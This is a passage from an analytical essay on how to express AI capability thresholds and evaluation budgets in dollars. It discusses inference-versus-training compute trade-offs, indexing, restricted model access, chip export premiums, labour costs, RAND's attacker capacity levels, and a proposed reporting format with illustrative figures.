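*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates this trade-off. Ruiloba Portilla made the estimate during a fellowship with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it is not MIRI's view. The team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers could evade that limit more easily if they could replace training with inference.

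According to the estimate, cutting training computing tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference computing (1.4 orders of magnitude). The supporting example gives a smaller ratio. To score 70% on the science test GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with 10²⁵. The increase in computing may be less than 14-fold, because a smaller model usually needs less computing per token.

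A developer with few tasks can save money by training a smaller model, even if each task then costs 25 times as much. Suppose the developer spends $10 million on training instead of $100 million, and a task that would have cost $20 with the larger model costs $500 with the smaller one. The larger model becomes cheaper overall only after 187,500 tasks.

This assumes that the smaller model can do the task at all. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off as token use grew, and that models trained with more computing scored higher at any given number of tokens. In a comparison of two open-weight models on a scientific programming test, gpt-oss-120b, trained with nine times as much computing as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that limits on training are still useful, but found that newer models can generally use more tokens before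 their scores level off.

A developer can also run a model at length to write training data for a better one. Ruiloba Portilla found that falling inference costs make this practical, but had no direct evidence that developers use the method to improve models repeatedly. A rule that counts only the final training run, as New York's did in June 2025, would probably leave out the computing used to write the data.

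That version did address longer running in another way, by requiring developers to test whether their models could become more dangerous when "executed with increased computational resources" or when someone used them to create another frontier model. The amended law drops this explicit requirement. Large developers still have to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and that duty doesn't prevent them from stating a budget per attempt.

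### Ways to update a threshold

Consumer price indexing suits an attacker's budget or a company's revenue, because it roughly preserves the money's value to whoever has it. Anthropic's $1,000 should follow expert wages, since it represented a day of expert work. A training cost would be better indexed to computing prices, which in the hypothetical would lower the $100 million to $34 million after three years. But the sum would then always equal the cost of 10²⁶ operations, so legislators could get the same result by omitting the dollar threshold.

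If a rule pairs a dollar limit with a physical one, falling prices can still exempt models unless exceeding either limit is enough. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both, so a fall in prices could exempt a model no matter how much computing was used to train it. If exceeding either had been enough, the computing limit would have kept covering the same models, but it would also have covered small companies once 10²⁶ operations became cheap.

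Readers can update a claim that a model can't do a task for a given sum, without rerunning the test, if the claim also states a physical unit such as tokens. Suppose GPT-6 Astra fails a task with a budget of $10,000, all spent on written tokens at $50 per million, which buys 200 million tokens. If the price later halves, the same test is evidence only about a $5,000 budget.

Thresholds set in physical units also go out of date, because better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore used "effective compute", roughly the computing a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. The company planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

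An inability claim can also have an expiry date, which should depend on how far the sum tested exceeds the sum in the claim. The earlier formula for when a cost will reach a given sum also gives how long this margin lasts. If costs fall by 30% a year, a failure at $20,000 supports a claim about $10,000 for 1.9 years. If they fall 13-fold a year, the rate Emberson and Roodman found, it supports the claim for about three months. A new harness or a better way of spending the money could invalidate the claim sooner.

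The two state laws rely on reviews instead. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, and New York's new AI office may recommend updates in annual reports from 2028. The existing thresholds stay in force until someone acts on the advice. SB 1047 would have let its agency change the computing limits directly, but if the agency had missed its first deadline, the original limits would have stayed in force.

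## What a dollar figure leaves out

Indexing can keep a dollar threshold up to date, but two people with the same $10,000 may still achieve very different things with it. One may have access to a restricted model, know more about the subject, or live where skilled workers earn less.

The argument for stating a budget as a single sum has five premises:

1. Every input the project needs is for sale to this buyer.
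2. The price does not depend on who the buyer is or how much they buy.
3. Inputs can replace one another.
4. The buyer can spend the money in the time available.
5. Today's prices reflect lasting conditions.

If all five are true, an evaluator who knows the sum doesn't need to know anything else about the buyer. But each is false in some real cases. Evaluators can correct for some of these failures by using different prices, but others have nothing to do with price.

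### Models that are not for sale

In June 2026, most people could not buy access to some of the most capable new models at any price. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic had taken Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, because a government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again, but only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

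OpenAI expected its restriction to last only weeks, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a public price by September. Other restrictions are part of how a company sells a product. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model that OpenAI released in November to a limited number of customers. OpenAI used it to search the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for security flaws. The search cost $1.2 million and covered 948 potential flaws, or about $1,270 each. Because access is limited, a criminal can't pay OpenAI $1,270 to find another. GPT-6 Astra is only a partial substitute, since OpenAI says the cybersecurity model outperforms it on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse the request.

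The Linux search used a restricted model, so it does not show that anyone with $1.2 million could repeat it. But if a restricted model fails at a task with a budget of $10,000, an outsider using a weaker model will probably fail too, so the test is a cautious basis for claiming that the task can't be done for that sum. Such a claim is less secure when it is based on tests of weaker public models, because it may become false when the developer opens access to the stronger one.

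### Prices that depend on the buyer

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. According to guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), the license requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad also needs a license. Smugglers sell the chips in China anyway, at a premium. The table gives reported prices for a server with eight Nvidia GPUs.

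| Date of report | GPU | Price in China | Price in the US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $420,000 to $490,000 | about $300,000 | 1.5 |
| April 2026 | B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| After April 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | B300 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 6 |

The 2025 figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025), which gives the premium but not the US price. The April figures are from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026). The later figures are from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

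With $10 million, a buyer in the US could get 18 of these servers at $550,000 each, while a buyer in China could get three at $3 million each. The November figures are asking prices, and buyers may not be paying them. *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* (Hindustan Times) warns that nobody has verified the listings and that many sellers may be middlemen or scammers. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reports that resellers in Shenzhen have run out of B300 servers and that buyers who want something immediately have to settle for older chips. If so, buyers there can't get a B300 right away even at the advertised price.

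The premium for buying a server is also a poor guide to the cost of renting one. The Standard reports rents in China of up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month on a one-year contract. If that pays for eight GPUs running continuously, each costs about $4.65 an hour. 方 reports that the hourly rent for a B300 in the US was $7.72 in October and $7.19 in late November. These figures suggest that an evaluator shouldn't multiply a Chinese company's rental costs by five or six, though they don't prove that renting is cheaper in China, because they are from different months and the Chinese price requires a year's commitment.

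The two countries' rents have since moved in opposite directions. In China, the rent for a B300 rose by almost 10% in the weeks after the US introduced a new rule on remote access. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centers. The rule requires overseas data centers that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, The Korea Times, 2026).

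The same rule makes access depend on quantity. It requires a license for chips going to a data center that will give companies from those countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 GPUs. At $2.50 an hour, renting that many for a year costs about $16 million. A Chinese company might therefore be able to spend $5 million at one data center without the operator needing a license, but not $50 million.

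Below the limit, a large project can still be possible but slow. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs could train V3 in about 57 days. At the same speed per GPU, 750 H100s would need about five months.

### Skill that a buyer cannot hire

An evaluator usually tests only one way of dividing a budget. The result applies to a buyer with different resources only if that buyer can make up for a shortage of one input by buying more of another. This is often possible with hardware, since a slower GPU can do the same work in more hours, but harder with expertise.

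The contractors who fixed issues in METR's software were skilled programmers, but they were much slower than METR's own staff because they did not know the software. Paying them more per hour would not have given them that knowledge.

Knowledge can also be useless without other inputs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that a company's stolen methods for training AI are valuable only to someone with enough computing, data and engineering talent to use them. A thief who lacks these could still sell the methods to someone who has them.

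Hiring an expert takes some skill as well. A buyer who knows nothing about law may choose the wrong person to label legal documents, and may not notice if the labels are poor.

AI agents might remove much of this difficulty by supplying expertise that their users lack. Safety tests are often meant to find out whether they can, so the evaluator should not assume it. Anthropic's own researchers ran the $20,000 search for flaws in OpenBSD, and the cost does not include their knowledge of how to set up such a search. A test of whether a novice could do the same for $20,000 would need novices to direct the model.

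### Work that takes time

Some projects can spend all their money at once. The thousand or so runs in the OpenBSD search could have been done on the same day with enough computers. In other projects, each step depends on the last. DeepSeek could not post-train V3 until it had finished pre-training it, and each record in the NanoGPT speedrun built on earlier ones.

A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how this limits what extra workers can do. If a project takes one person T hours, a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, and n people divide the rest evenly, it takes

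T × (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a fifth of the 1,650 hours of human work on the NanoGPT contest had to happen in sequence.

| People | Hours until finished | Labor cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,650 | $250,000 |
| 10 | 462 | $250,000 |
| 100 | 343 | $250,000 |

The cost stays the same because each person is paid only for hours worked. However many people are hired, the work would take at least 330 hours, about eight working weeks. The $250,000 figure alone doesn't show whether the work would take two months or most of a year, which matters if the buyer has a deadline or if defenders need time to respond.

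Shortages can also cause delays. The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026) reports that the supply of chips and data centers cannot keep up with demand. A buyer with enough money for 10,000 GPU hours may have to wait for the GPUs.

### Prices below cost

The Straits Times also describes how AI companies attracted customers by charging very low prices at their investors' expense. Kevin Simback of Delphi Labs, a startup incubator, calls this "subsidised intelligence" and thinks it is ending, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public and need to make money. The article doesn't give the cost of providing the service, so the size of the subsidy is unknown.

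Suppose a provider charges 60 cents for tokens that cost it $1 to supply. To break even, it would have to raise the price by two-thirds. The tokens for one attempt at the document-sorting project would then cost $667 instead of $400. If the cost of the same result is otherwise falling fivefold a year, that decline would offset the increase in less than four months.

Flat-rate subscriptions can hide a larger gap. If losing a plan raises a buyer's bill tenfold and prices fall fivefold each year, the bill would take about 17 months to return to its old level.

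The right price to use depends on the question. A claim about what someone can do with $1,000 this month should use the price people pay, including through subscriptions, because an attacker benefits from a subsidy as much as anyone else. A claim meant to last several years should use the cost of supplying the service. The prices of open-weight models provide a rough check on that cost, because competition keeps them close to it.

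Government policy can also make a price temporary. The asking price of a B300 server in China roughly tripled between April and November 2026 as enforcement tightened. President Trump has said that the US may allow sales of this generation of chips to China in two to three years, once a newer generation exists. If that happens, most of the premium could disappear.

### Free inputs

A dollar figure leaves out any input that is free to the buyer, even if the project would be impossible without it. The document-sorting agent, for example, starts from a model downloaded for free. Leaving the model out of the budget is reasonable, because anyone else who tried the project could download it too.

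A stolen model is different, because most people don't have it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from RAND (2024), cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. It puts the computing needed to run a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would pay for at least 200 million tokens. A thief with $1,000 could therefore use a model that would cost tens of millions of dollars to reproduce. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

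Computing can also be free to the user. OpenAI says it searches open-source software for flaws without charge, so the people who maintain Linux paid nothing for a $1.2 million search. They could truthfully say they dealt with 948 potential flaws at no charge, but that would not help another project work out what the same service costs.

A criminal who breaks into a company's cloud account can use GPUs for free. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which methods of stealing AI secrets were feasible for different attackers, the experts judged that even the least capable could exploit exposed login details. The same method could give an attacker access to computing, so an attacker with little money may still have many GPUs.

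To account for this, an evaluator can calculate two totals:

resources used = money spent + replacement cost of free inputs

Someone who spends $1,000 on tokens and uses 4,000 stolen GPU hours worth $2.50 each has used $11,000 of resources. The $1,000 figure applies to people who can steal the same computing, and the $11,000 figure to people who would have to rent it.

### The same sum in different countries

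The document-sorting project spends $1,200 on labels, which buys 40 hours of work at $30 an hour but would buy about 312 hours at the median minimum wage of $3.85 an hour.

Hiring over the internet makes the buyer's location matter less, because an agent in California can pay an annotator in Kenya. Location still matters when the work requires local knowledge or physical presence. For example, someone has to be in Washington to count pigeons there, and an annotator who doesn't know American law may label American contracts badly however much they are paid.

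The difference is larger for projects that consist mostly of skilled labor. Suppose a programmer costs $20,000 a year in one country and $200,000 in another. A group with $100,000 can hire five programmers for a year in the first country or one for six months in the second. A claim that no group could do a dangerous task for $100,000 should be based on the lowest wage at which people with the necessary skills can be hired.

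### RAND's five levels of attacker

The main alternative to a single sum is a list of separate limits on money, people, time and so on. RAND's 2024 report uses such a list to define five levels of "operational capacity" (OC) for attackers who might steal an AI model. The 2026 report uses the same definitions. Each definition describes the most capable operation at that level.

| Level | People and expertise | Time | Budget | Existing resources |
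|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target organization |
| **OC2:** professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure, no access |
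| **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in similar fields whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus state resources as in OC4 |

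OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher at the target company, who have much less money and expertise than a criminal group but significant access.

OC1 covers hobbyist hackers, and OC2 covers many individual professionals. OC3 covers insiders, well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations and industrial spies. OC4 covers many intelligence agencies, and RAND says the leading countries can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable countries consider most important.

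Someone who looked only at budgets would misjudge several kinds of attacker. A disgruntled researcher with $500 would look like an amateur, although RAND groups insiders with criminals who have $1 million because defending against them takes a similar investment. A person with $1 million and no security training would look like a crime syndicate. The budget rises from $1 million at OC3 to $10 million at OC4, but an OC4 attacker also has legal cover from a government, which a criminal group could not get by raising another $9 million.

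The budgets also depend on what people are paid, or on whether they include pay at all. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues estimated for AI researchers, the 100 people in OC4 would cost $33 million, more than three times the whole budget. Either the attackers earn far less or the budget doesn't cover their salaries.

RAND also urges care with estimates of what an attack costs, because attackers can reuse their methods. An analyst might estimate that buying or developing a way to take control of a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000, but a government that already has such a method can use it again for much less. If it used the method in 20 operations, the $500,000 would average out to $25,000 per operation, and the next operation would cost even less.

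RAND acknowledges that its five levels simplify many factors into one scale, and tells readers to choose the level that fits best and adjust their defenses where an attacker differs from it. The person with $1 million and no training does not fit any level well. An AI agent makes the fit worse, because one person with a capable agent might do work that used to take ten people.

### Why keep the dollar figure

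Separate limits describe a buyer better than a single sum does, but they make systems hard to compare. Suppose two systems can do the same task with the following inputs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | 10 | 300 |
| Hours of labor | 50 | 5 |
| Cost with labor at $30 an hour | $1,525 | $900 |
| Cost with labor at $3.85 an hour | $218 | $769 |

Neither system uses less of both inputs. With GPUs at $2.50 an hour, B is cheaper for a buyer who pays $30 an hour for labor, and A is cheaper for a buyer who pays $3.85. To work out which is cheaper, a buyer needs to know how much of each input the systems use, as well as the prices.

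Buyers also change which models they use in order to save money. The Straits Times reports that some companies are responding to higher bills with free open models or smaller specialized ones. Others split a large task into steps and give each step to the cheapest model that can do it. One consultant puts the price of a million tokens at $15 for a large model and about 5 cents for a small one. A test that gives each system a fixed number of tokens from one model doesn't measure what a buyer could achieve by switching or combining models.

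Testing separate limits on each input requires many more tests than testing dollar budgets. Five inputs with three possible limits each give 243 combinations, while three dollar budgets need only three tests.

An evaluator can solve part of the problem by using the prices that the buyer would pay, such as $3 million for a B300 server for a company in China, or the local wage for labor. But no price can account for a model that the buyer isn't allowed to use, a deadline that is too short, or expertise that the buyer doesn't have. The evaluator has to state these conditions alongside the sum.

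### A format that includes both

An evaluator can publish a dollar total together with the quantities and conditions behind it. The entries below, all invented, show how this might look for the document-sorting project if an agent made eight attempts and produced a good enough model in two of them.

| Entry | Document-sorting project |
|---|---|
| System | Named model and harness, with permission to rent GPUs, buy data and hire people |
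| Quantities used once | One dataset, 40 hours of annotation |
| Quantities per attempt | 200 GPU hours on an H100, 40 million tokens |
| Prices on December 1, 2026 | $1,500 for the dataset, $2.50 per GPU hour, $10 per million tokens |
| Wage | $30 an hour for annotators in the US |
| Setup cost | $2,700 |
| Cost per attempt | $900 |
| Attempts and successes | Eight attempts, two successes |
| Free inputs | An open-weight model that anyone can download; five hours of a lawyer's advice, worth about $750 |
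| Time | One week for annotation, then one week per attempt; attempts can run at the same time |
| Access and expertise | Agent's model on general sale; dataset for sale only to law firms; a machine learning engineer wrote the instructions |
| **Total spent** | **$9,900** |
| **Expected cost of one success** | **$6,300** |

The expected cost is the setup cost plus $900 divided by the success rate of 25%. Readers in other circumstances can replace the entries that don't apply to them:

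| Change | Expected cost of one success |
|---|---|
| None | $6,300 |
| Buyer pays for the lawyer's advice | $7,050 |
| GPU price doubles | $8,300 |
| Token price halves | $5,500 |
| Annotators earn $3.85 an hour and work equally well | $5,254 |

Readers need the number of attempts to judge how uncertain these figures are. With two successes in eight independent attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 65%, so the expected cost, given as $6,300, could be between about $4,100 and $31,000. That range is much wider than the differences in the table.

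Some readers can't adapt the total to their own case by changing a price. A buyer that isn't a law firm can't get the dataset, so it would need a new test with different data. If the project succeeded only because of the engineer's instructions, someone without the engineer's knowledge could spend the same $6,300 and get nothing that works.
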